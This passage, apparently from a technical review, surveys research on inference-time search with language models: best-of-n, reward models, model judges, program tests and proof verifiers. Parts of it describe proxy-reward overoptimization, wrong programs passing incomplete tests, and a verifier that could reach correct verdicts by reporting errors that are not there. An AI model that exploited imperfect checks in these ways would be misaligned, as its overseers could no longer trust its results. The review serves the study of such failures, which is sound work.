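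Real scores aren't exactly bell-shaped, and many judges use a short scale, a case Iyengar also covers. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 10, a long search will turn up some tens, and success settles at the share of tens that are right. That share can be better or worse than a/s, the average over all acceptable answers. But when Yano and colleagues examined real reward models, wrong answers often had the wider spread, so the decline could happen in practice.

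Even when an imperfect scorer would eventually select right answers, its failure rate falls slowly as the number of draws grows. If scores are bell-shaped, the rate falls only as a power of the number of draws, rather than exponentially as it does with a perfect selector. A firm that pays for each draw would therefore have reason to stop searching earlier on goals it can only score than on goals it can check exactly.

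### Learning to reason with and without a check

The results so far concern selection among finished answers. The argument also relied on models that check and repair their own work, and the most relevant theorem about such models concerns training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of teaching a model to use a budget of H tokens per answer. In imitation, the model learns to copy n written solutions that reach the right answer, possibly after mistakes. In verification, an annotator marks n of the model's own attempts, a verifier learns from the marks, and training steers the model towards answers the verifier scores highly.

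Under certain conditions, verification outperforms imitation by a gap that grows at least as fast as √H, where H is the token budget. The proof compares how far each method falls short of the best expert that stays reasonably close to the original model. If n is the amount of training data, imitation falls short by at least roughly H/√n in the worst case, while a simple verification method falls short by at most roughly H/n. When the data grows with the token budget, so that n = H, imitation's shortfall is at least roughly √H, while verification's is at most roughly constant.

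The intuition is that good solutions vary. One may reach the answer in 50 tokens, and another only after 2,000 tokens of digression. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the whole mixture, including the digressions, because its training treats both solutions simply as successes. A model trained on scores can learn to favour the quicker approaches.

The conditions are fairly specific:

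- The reward is zero for each token until the solution appears and one for each token after that, so it counts speed as well as correctness.
- The original model's solutions must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer.
- The original model must already produce, reasonably often, attempts that are clearly better than its own average.
- The number of training examples must grow at least in proportion to the token budget.

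The √H gap is a difference in reward, not a ratio, and the largest possible reward is H. At H = 10,000, leaving out constants, the guaranteed gap is 100 out of a possible 10,000, and this share shrinks as the budget grows. The gap is only a lower bound, and Setlur and colleagues argue separately that the verified model also solves problems that the imitator misses. The practical difference was larger in their experiments on MATH, where best-of-n with a trained verifier used tokens about eight times as efficiently as a model trained to imitate searches. But imitation did better by about two percentage points on the problems whose solutions varied least, and fell behind by nearly five on those whose solutions varied most.

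The annotator marks only training problems, so the theorem supports an advantage for any goal where somebody can reliably mark many attempts, even if the eventual user can't. The theorem is much harder to apply to advice, because advice to Bob doesn't become correct at a particular token and people would dispute the marks.

### Tasks with no fixed right answer

The formulas take it for granted that every answer is either right or wrong. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks how far the request determines the right output in the first place. Let X be the request and Y the output that the person wants. The "reliability ceiling" is

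R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output before anyone reads the request, measured in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the request removes. Suppose that 16 wedding toasts are equally likely to be the one wanted, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. If the request narrows them to four, 2 bits remain and R* is 0.5. A few questions about the couple might narrow the four to two. The choice between the last two depends on which guest one asks.

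Majumdar calls the part that more information could remove the resolvable gap, and the rest the subjective gap. Each is a quarter of the total for the toast. The two gaps define three classes of task:

- Fully verifiable tasks have neither gap. Examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification, such as the function that returns the second-largest distinct value.
- Ideally verifiable tasks have only a resolvable gap. If the request leaves out the word "distinct", nobody can say whether the answer for [5, 5, 4] is 5 or 4 without asking the user. Majumdar also puts factual questions and medical diagnosis here.
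- Unverifiable tasks have a subjective gap. Majumdar's examples include creative writing and open-ended advice.

Majumdar proves that no fixed verifier can be perfectly accurate on unverifiable tasks. One reader accepts a poem that another rejects, but the verifier receives only the request and the poem, so it must give both readers the same verdict. Having many good poems would not by itself prevent perfect accuracy, because a verifier can accept them all. In the success formula, an imperfect verifier has either f above zero or t below one.

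The proof doesn't show how large those errors are. If readers disagree about one poem in a hundred, a fixed verifier could still be excellent. We can also avoid the result by making the reader's approval part of the goal. If the goal is "write a toast that this particular guest will like", somebody can check the toast by asking the guest. But for advice to Bob, this replaces "help Bob think it through" with "say what Bob will approve of", which is a different goal and much closer to persuasion.

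These classes also don't correspond to ease of checking. A fully verifiable task has a determined answer, but computing it may be infeasible. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. Inference-time search has to check answers within the time a user will wait, so in practice this question would behave more like an open-ended task.

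Another of Majumdar's arguments bears on verifier-guided search, which scores unfinished answers. Errors in code tend to show up nearby, as an unmatched bracket or a wrong type, so a check can catch them early, but whether a line of a poem works may depend on lines not yet written. This is plausible, though the supporting measurements cover stretches of only 32 tokens, too short to reveal a badly designed program or a well-prepared ending. Majumdar also finds that scores on most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. This fits the theory, but it could also be because graders of writing rarely give full marks.

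### What theory can't supply

Whether the premise holds for real goals depends mainly on f, and no theorem gives the value of f. With p = 0.10 and t = 0.95, the ceiling is 91% if f is 0.01, 68% if it is 0.05, and 17% if it is 0.50. If a model judge could recognize bad advice 99 times in 100 (f = 0.01), search would improve advice almost as much as it improves mathematics. Someone who doubts that search favours checkable goals can accept every formula above and argue that judges are, or soon will be, that good.

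The value of f depends on which model writes the wrong answers as well as on the check. Iyengar reports that one set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. A higher p raises the ceiling and a higher f lowers it, so a better model may gain less from selection than its accuracy suggests.

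Measuring f requires a sample of answers already marked right or wrong by a more trustworthy standard than the check. Programmers can write a longer set of tests, and mathematicians can look up the answer. For advice to Bob, a researcher could ask a panel of experts, or ask Bob again in ten years, and the two might disagree about which advice was good. Either standard would give a value of f and a precision ceiling, but f would count only the answers that pass the check and fail that standard. If the panel prefers advice that merely sounds wise, that advice counts as right in the formula, and a search that finds more of it looks like an improvement.

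## Experiments where answers can be checked exactly

Researchers measure how much an exact check helps by using problems whose answers they can already check. They sample many attempts at each problem from a model, mark every attempt with tests, an answer key or a proof checker, and calculate coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. They then have another method choose one attempt per problem without access to the marks, and measure how often its choice is correct. The difference between coverage and this rate is how much an exact check would improve on that method when choosing among the same attempts.

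This method only works where an exact check exists, because the researchers need one to score the results even if the selector never sees it. It can measure how much a selector loses by not having the check, but not how well search would work on a goal that has no exact check, such as helping Bob think through his vote.

### What thousands of attempts buy

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, when most tests allowed one. Three of their five problem sets could be checked automatically: programming-contest problems with tests, mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean, and real bug reports from open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). The other two, the easy GSM8K and the harder MATH, contained mathematics problems in ordinary words. The researchers could check these because they already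 had the answers, which someone with a new problem would lack.

On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one worked for 56% of the bugs, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Google's Gemma-2B, a much weaker model, solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points.

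On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the attempts without the answer key by taking the most common answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The precision ceiling predicts this kind of plateau for an imperfect scorer, and a vote misses any correct answer that isn't the most common one.

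An answer key checks only the final answer, so some of this coverage may be luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% when given 10,000 attempts. Many answers in competition mathematics are small whole numbers, which a weak model can guess. No Pythia model solved any contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code, but it is also much harder to write a working program by accident. Luck seems to matter less for the stronger Llama model. The researchers read 105 of its GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in 96.

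Exact checks can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Of 122 contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected programs known to be correct, in some cases because the problem allowed several valid outputs and the tests accepted only one. Such rejections have little effect in the success formula, but the formula assumes that each correct answer has an independent chance of passing. If a test accepts only one of several valid outputs, further attempts succeed only if a program happens to produce that output.

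The 56% figure also depends on having tests in advance, because the same tests were used to choose and grade the fixes. Somebody with a new bug often has no finished tests for it. Where tests were available in 2024, repeated attempts with one model could fix more bugs for less money than single attempts with a more expensive one. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug fixed 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

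### How difficulty limits the gains

A model with a fixed computing budget can make fresh attempts at a problem or revise an earlier one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how best to divide the budget between the two, using Google's PaLM 2-S* and 500 MATH problems. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries. On easy problems, using the whole budget for revisions worked best, presumably because the first answer was nearly right. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better, since revising may not fix a wrong approach. On the hardest fifth, extra computing helped very little.

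Matching the method to each problem's difficulty gave about the same accuracy as best-of-n with a quarter of the computing, for example 64 samples instead of 256. But this comparison leaves out the computing used to sort the problems by difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. A practical version would need to estimate difficulty in advance with much less computing.

Even in mathematics, search can go wrong when no exact check is available during inference. In these experiments, the answer key graded the final results, but a trained verifier chose among the candidates. On easy problems, a beam search guided by the verifier's scores got worse as the budget grew. Some of the solutions it selected consisted of repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. The model that made revisions turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so it needed the verifier or a vote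 to choose among its versions.

Snell and colleagues also tested whether extra attempts could replace a bigger model. When both models had the same total computing for training and use, the small model with search often beat one about 14 times its size on easy and medium problems. The larger model was usually the better use of that computing for hard problems, or when the developer expected very heavy use.

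Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested nine models on a wider range of problems in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. Their eight problem sets included science questions, scheduling meetings, mazes and two classic hard puzzles from computer science. In the travelling-salesman puzzle, the model must find the shortest route that visits every point. In 3SAT, it must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions.

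Models trained for long reasoning did better on all eight sets, though the gains varied widely. On scheduling, accuracy held up fairly well as the constraints tightened, and the models wrote steadily more. On the travelling-salesman puzzle, they stopped writing more at about the sixth level of difficulty, and accuracy fell quickly. The reasoning models also did worse on chemistry and biology questions than on physics, although they wrote more about them. A program can mark the answers to all of these problems exactly, so ease of checking can't alone determine how much extra reasoning helps.

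The researchers then simulated a perfect verifier, which improved results for every model on every set. With many attempts, GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, went from 42% to 95% on easy travelling-salesman puzzles and nearly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On hard puzzles, many attempts barely helped because they produced few right answers for a verifier to select.

A perfect verifier is much more realistic for some of these puzzles than for others. Anyone can check a 3SAT answer by substituting the values. In the routing puzzle, you can measure a proposed route but can't easily tell whether a shorter one exists. The researchers could tell only because they had computed the best routes in advance.

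Multiple choice also makes a perfect verifier look more useful than it is, because someone guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of picking the right one at least once in five tries. Balachandran and colleagues compared the best reasoning model's average score with the score the weakest model would get if a perfect verifier chose among its five answers. The gap was only 3.5 points on the science questions and 5.5 on a set about spatial relationships, both multiple choice. It was large on 3SAT, the travelling-salesman puzzle and the two mathematics sets, where guessing is harder.

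### From mathematics to medicine

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, used newer models and far larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. A model could submit an answer, think again and resubmit up to 999 times. In half the runs, it received feedback on whether each submission was right, and in the other half it got the same neutral acknowledgement every time. Including earlier results on hacking tasks, the study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks.

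The table gives results for the five main benchmarks. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that share the same budget, and the ten count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Marking | Usual and larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long run → ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Program | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
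| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | Model with answer key | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Tests | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Tests | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Model with doctors' checklist | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

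The gains from larger budgets don't closely match how easy the answers are to check. Scores on the two benchmarks with software tests barely rose, but their usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. The medical benchmark's budget grew more than 600-fold, with just as little effect. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because the set had only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 8 points.

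AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, links the flat medical result to weak feedback. According to this explanation, extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. The hacking results fit this well. In 71 exercises, a model had to find a hidden piece of text to prove that it had broken into a system, and success was still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit less well, because the models had no tools there either, yet they gained about 8 points even without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the medical result, including gaps in the models' knowledge and limits in the marking.

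With ten short runs, however, medicine gained more than any other subject. Some of the candidate replies were better, and someone with the doctors' checklist could have picked them out, but a patient has no such checklist. The standard was also modest, since a reply only had to reach the median score to succeed, and none earned full marks. Jan Leike's colleagues at Anthropic had guessed that fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning. The flat result for longer runs fits that guess, but the result for separate runs suggests that a good enough selector could still help.

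The scoring rule understates this problem, because it counts each run's best submission even when the model didn't know which one that was. When McFadyen and colleagues judged each run by a single submission instead, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most in medicine, where models often gave a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a working fix kept it. Being able to run the code probably helped them recognize that they were done.

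Telling models whether their answers were correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The gains were 16 and 13 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and the difference on FrontierMath was not statistically clear. Feedback may have added less information on those two benchmarks because models could already run code there. On the exam, models kept submitting short answers for a dozen or more rounds, and some of the gain may come from guessing one plausible answer after another. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to make such guessing harder.

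Choosing among separate runs may matter less as models improve. Newer models gained less from it on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones. If most of the search happens within a single run, success depends more on whether the model detects its own mistakes and less on an outside selector.

### Different selectors on the same candidates

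Mathematics and medicine differ in many ways besides how answers are checked. A cleaner comparison keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only the method of choosing among them. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks.

For the programming part, five inexpensive models each tried to write three programs for each of 100 contest problems, which makes 500 cases. The same model then read its three programs and named the one to submit. It could also run them on the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem. Hidden tests decided whether the submitted program was correct. Afterwards, Yang and colleagues went back to the saved programs and applied other rules to them:

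| Rule | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, nothing to choose | 419 |
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if the judge gives no usable choice | 437 |
| Program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
| Coverage (at least one of the three is correct) | 457 |

Making three attempts and having a judge choose among them did worse than making a single attempt. Choosing by running the public examples beat the judge by 77 cases. Most of that gap came from judges failing to name a choice in the required format, rather than from poor judgment. Without a usable choice, the case counted as a failure even when all three programs were correct. Keeping the first non-empty program in those cases recovered 61 of the 77. GLM-5, for instance, had at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, and in 27 of the 33 failures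 it had made no choice.

That leaves at most 16 cases in which a judge chose a wrong program over a right one that the examples would have found. The true number may be lower, since the fallback rule keeps the first program, which is sometimes wrong too. Still, in the 98 cases where the candidates included both right and wrong programs, the public examples led to a right one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback. Dropping the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

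Public examples are a fairly weak check by themselves, because a program can pass all of them and still fail the hidden tests. In 465 cases, programs tied for the best score, and the rule was to take the earliest. Yang and colleagues also tried using the judge only to break ties, and got 452 correct, one fewer than without it. The weak check may have been enough because the models could run the same examples while writing their programs, which probably removed many of the bad ones before selection began.

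For the mathematics problems, which had no public examples, the researchers compared the judge, again with the fallback, to a majority vote over the same three answers. The judge was correct in 186 of 292 cases and the vote in 182, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote was 12% to 21% cheaper. For at least one model, the losses in mathematics were errors of judgment. Qwen3-Next had a correct answer among its three for 38 problems. It submitted a correct answer for 30 of them and made a definite but wrong choice on the other eight.

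Yang and colleagues also had two of the models criticize and revise their own answers. On average this changed accuracy by less than one point in both mathematics and programming.

Extra attempts were often worse value than a better model. At full price, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three attempts and a judge solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model in the comparison, solved 57 in one attempt at about 10 cents per problem. DeepSeek's price falls by about half outside peak hours, which makes its setup slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. In programming, DeepSeek's model solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt, so a selector could add almost nothing. Opus solved 93, but six of its seven failures were programs that passed once the researchers installed numpy, a common mathematics library, on the grading computer.

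SELF-POT also includes 160 tasks in which an agent operates apps, such as email or shopping. A program can check exactly whether the agent achieved the goal, but none of the extra computing raised average success. The agent's actions change the apps, so the system couldn't carry out several attempts and keep the best. It could only compare plans before acting or review its progress along the way. Comparing plans lowered average success by more than four points, and regular reviews reduced the number of tasks DeepSeek's model completed from 78 to 55. Much of the loss from comparing plans came from two models that often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so these results are weak evidence of whether good planning would help. But they illustrate Karpathy's point that practice requires the ability to start again, as does best-of-n.

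Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the contrast between programming and mathematics to feedback alone, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and type. Their comparison of selectors avoids this problem by staying within programming, but it measures only what the public examples add to the final choice, not what they contributed while the models were writing. A trial that hid the examples during both writing and selection for a random half of the problems would give a better estimate of how much having a check improves programming results.

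## Experiments where a vote, a reward model or another model does the checking

Most requests come without tests or an answer key, so a search has to choose among its candidates by a less reliable method, such as a vote, a reward model's scores or another language model's judgment. The gain from search then depends mainly on how often the method accepts wrong answers, which experiments can measure.

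### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. By 2022 researchers had often seen answers get worse when a system pushed too hard for a high score, but measuring this effect well would have required a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models. Best-of-n then picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and the researchers used the gold model's score to measure that answer's quality.

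To measure how hard best-of-n pushes on the proxy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

KL is 0 with one answer, because there are no others to choose from. It is about 1.4 with ten answers, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10 with 60,000.

If d is the square root of KL, the gold score of the chosen answer, relative to the average answer, closely follows

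R = d(α − βd).

α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25, and measure quality in standard deviations of the gold score. Choosing among ten answers then improves quality by 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, is still 0.95 with 1,000, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a user who sees only that score can't tell when quality starts to fall.

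Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of a search with 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more reliable. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers didn't make the problem worse, although selection improved its answers less.

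Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the noise is bell-shaped, a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so quality rises more slowly but doesn't fall.

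This experiment is unusually relevant to open-ended goals because the instructions had no answer key. But the gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the results show how far a proxy can drift from the gold model without measuring any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### A more cautious way to use the scores

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is right about every answer except one, which deserves a 0 but gets a 1. If the language model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001. But 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of including the bad answer, and best-of-n will choose it if no other answer gets a 1.

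Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of a good comparison method is at most

C/n + √(nε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C measures how rare good answers are. (If one attempt in ten is right, C is 10.) The first term shrinks as the search finds better answers, and the second grows as it finds more of the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues prove that in bad cases the growth is real, not just a weakness of the bound. A user therefore has to stop somewhere in between, at a point that may differ for every request.

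Their remedy, called InferenceTimePessimism, makes the top score less decisive:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1. The user chooses β (unrelated to Gao's), and a larger value makes the method more cautious.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and return the first one accepted.

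Suppose one answer out of 100 scores 1.0, 20 score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. Best-of-n always returns the answer that scored 1.0. With β = 0.1, λ is one third, and the cautious method returns that answer only about 7% of the time. Otherwise it returns one of the 20 that scored 0.8. This is better than best-of-n if the top score is a mistake, but worse if that answer really is the best. In return, the method guarantees that, for a fixed β, extra draws will never push performance below a certain level.

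The practical benefit was modest. Huang and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics, competition mathematics and exam questions, with 8,192 draws per problem. On school mathematics, the smallest of four reward models made best-of-n 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while the cautious method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%. Many of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because the researchers picked the best β for each case but always gave best-of-n all 8,192 draws, and it might have done better with fewer.

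These answers were all either right or wrong. According to the theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal in such cases. Huang and colleagues expect caution to help more when quality varies by degree, but they tested this only in a preliminary trial on general instructions.

### Tests that miss mistakes

Program tests are usually more reliable than a reward model, but they only cover the inputs their writers thought to include. To see how much this matters, Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of simple programming problems that have both a short set of tests and a much longer one. They selected programs using the short set, then used the longer set to check whether those programs were correct. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the short set because it contained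 only whole numbers. Other programs passed even though they failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the short tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in ways the tests didn't measure. For example, they followed naming instructions less often. When the penalty for a hidden bug was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, and when the penalty was high enough, it was best to make none.

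This seems to conflict with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of a model's wrong programs when the model is stronger. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this share was 0.97 across 17 models on one collection and 0.95 across ten models on another. Iyengar calls the finding a replication of Stroebl's result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass.

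Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the correct ones and four of the wrong ones. Then 4 of the 24 passing programs are wrong, or 17%. Suppose a strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the correct ones and three of the wrong ones. Then 3 of the 93 passing programs are wrong, or about 3%, even though a wrong program from the strong model is six times as likely to pass.

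The likely reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, so a given set of tests catches a smaller share of them as models improve, even if no model games the tests deliberately. Reward models have a similar problem, but it is easier to fix. For 16 of 19 reward models, a fixed threshold let through more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the thresholds so that right answers from the two Llama models passed equally often. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset, so the fix is to write more tests.

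### When judges share a mistake

A model judge can assess an answer to almost any question, so it is the obvious choice when there are no tests. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. On MATH-500, the judges on average accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones.

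The eight judges often made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

There is an exact condition for when extra judges make things worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one randomly chosen judge accepts, and let T_k and F_k be the shares that a majority of k such verdicts accepts. For a given question, the majority lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

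F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Accepting more wrong answers is not enough on its own. In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, a large panel accepts 60% of wrong answers where one judge accepts 47%, but it also accepts every right answer where one judge accepts only 60%. The ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

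On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but mostly by very little, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased the acceptance of right ones. With 64 candidates per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. Both sets have answer keys, so ease of checking doesn't explain why extra verdicts helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500.

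Someone deciding whether to pay for more judges would need to test them on questions with known answers. Even then, the judges' average error rates can give a poor estimate of the gain. On GPQA, a forecast based on these averages predicted a gain of 10 points, about twice the actual gain, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

A judge can also lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to judge. An agent with one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs. When a model judge could veto the fix, the rate dropped to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

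### Combining judges and training them

Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines many reward models and model judges into one score. It estimates how reliable each one is, largely from how they agree and disagree with each other, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

The paper fits curves to Weaver's results with a small model of 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the curves put accuracy after 100 attempts per question at about 58% for a majority vote, 68% for an unweighted combination of verifiers, and 69% for Weaver. Nearly all the improvement over voting there came from using many verifiers rather than from weighting them. On a set of college-level questions, the curves give 81% for the unweighted combination and 84% for Weaver, with coverage of 98%, though lucky guesses inflate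 the coverage figure.

Iyengar tested Weaver's scores separately. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer succeeded 86% of the time with four candidates and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for the model judges. On GPQA, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, less often than using a single judge's verdict. Without an answer key, it would have been hard to know whether to use the scores or the judges.

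A model can also be trained specifically to choose among solutions. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) gave a small model between 2 and 16 solutions to a problem, of which at least one and at most half were correct, and rewarded it for picking a correct one. The table shows its results when choosing among eight solutions on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT) and a programming benchmark.

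| Method | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 45% | 25% | 33% |
| Most common answer | 63% | 25% | – |
| Selector before training | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Selector trained on mathematics | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Selector trained on programming | 57% | 26% | 37% |
| Coverage | 70% | 53% | 46% |

On AIME, a vote did almost as well as the trained selector. On HMMT, the vote didn't help, while the selector closed about 40% of the gap between single-solution accuracy and coverage. In programming, the selector closed only about a quarter of the gap. Toshniwal and colleagues partly blame the tests that supplied the rewards, which sometimes passed buggy programs and failed good ones. If they are right, measurability bias also affects judges, because judges learn best where there is already a good check to train them.

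The selector trained only on mathematics was nearly as good at choosing programs as the one trained on programming. It also worked on solutions by stronger models than the one that wrote its training examples. When it chose among a larger model's solutions to AIME 2025, it raised accuracy from 69% to 78%, slightly above a vote. These results give some hope that judges trained on checkable tasks will be useful elsewhere, though programming is not very far from mathematics.

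### Looking for errors in proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is harder to check than a numerical answer. An answer key covers only the conclusion, and translating a research proof for a proof checker can take a lot of work. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) combines a generator that writes proofs, a verifier that looks for problems in them, and a further check on the verifier. Without this check, the verifier could reach the right verdict by reporting an error that isn't there.

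Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, also separate finding errors from confirming them. They have in mind an expert who can read only a few of the many proofs that AI systems produce. Right proofs are rare, so the verifier should reject as many wrong ones as possible while losing very few right ones. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts, and splits those again where it makes sense.
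2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists specific possible errors.
3. A validator looks at the problem, the full proof and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof, and repeats this 16 times.
4. The system rejects the proof if any alleged error gets enough "serious" verdicts.

The method is based on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one, just as checking a solution is often easier than producing it. Nie and colleagues compared the method with 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b throughout, choosing a fairly weak model to imitate problems too hard for the judge to solve. The table gives each method's false acceptance rate when it may reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

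| Proofs | 16 verdicts on the whole proof | Propose and validate errors | Same, with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Asking the original question more often didn't produce these gains. Going from 16 to 64 verdicts on the whole proof barely changed the results on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. This fits Iyengar's finding on MATH-500 and suggests that changing the question can help where repeating it doesn't. However, the new method used a lot of tokens, roughly 187,000 per proof on Hard2Verify.

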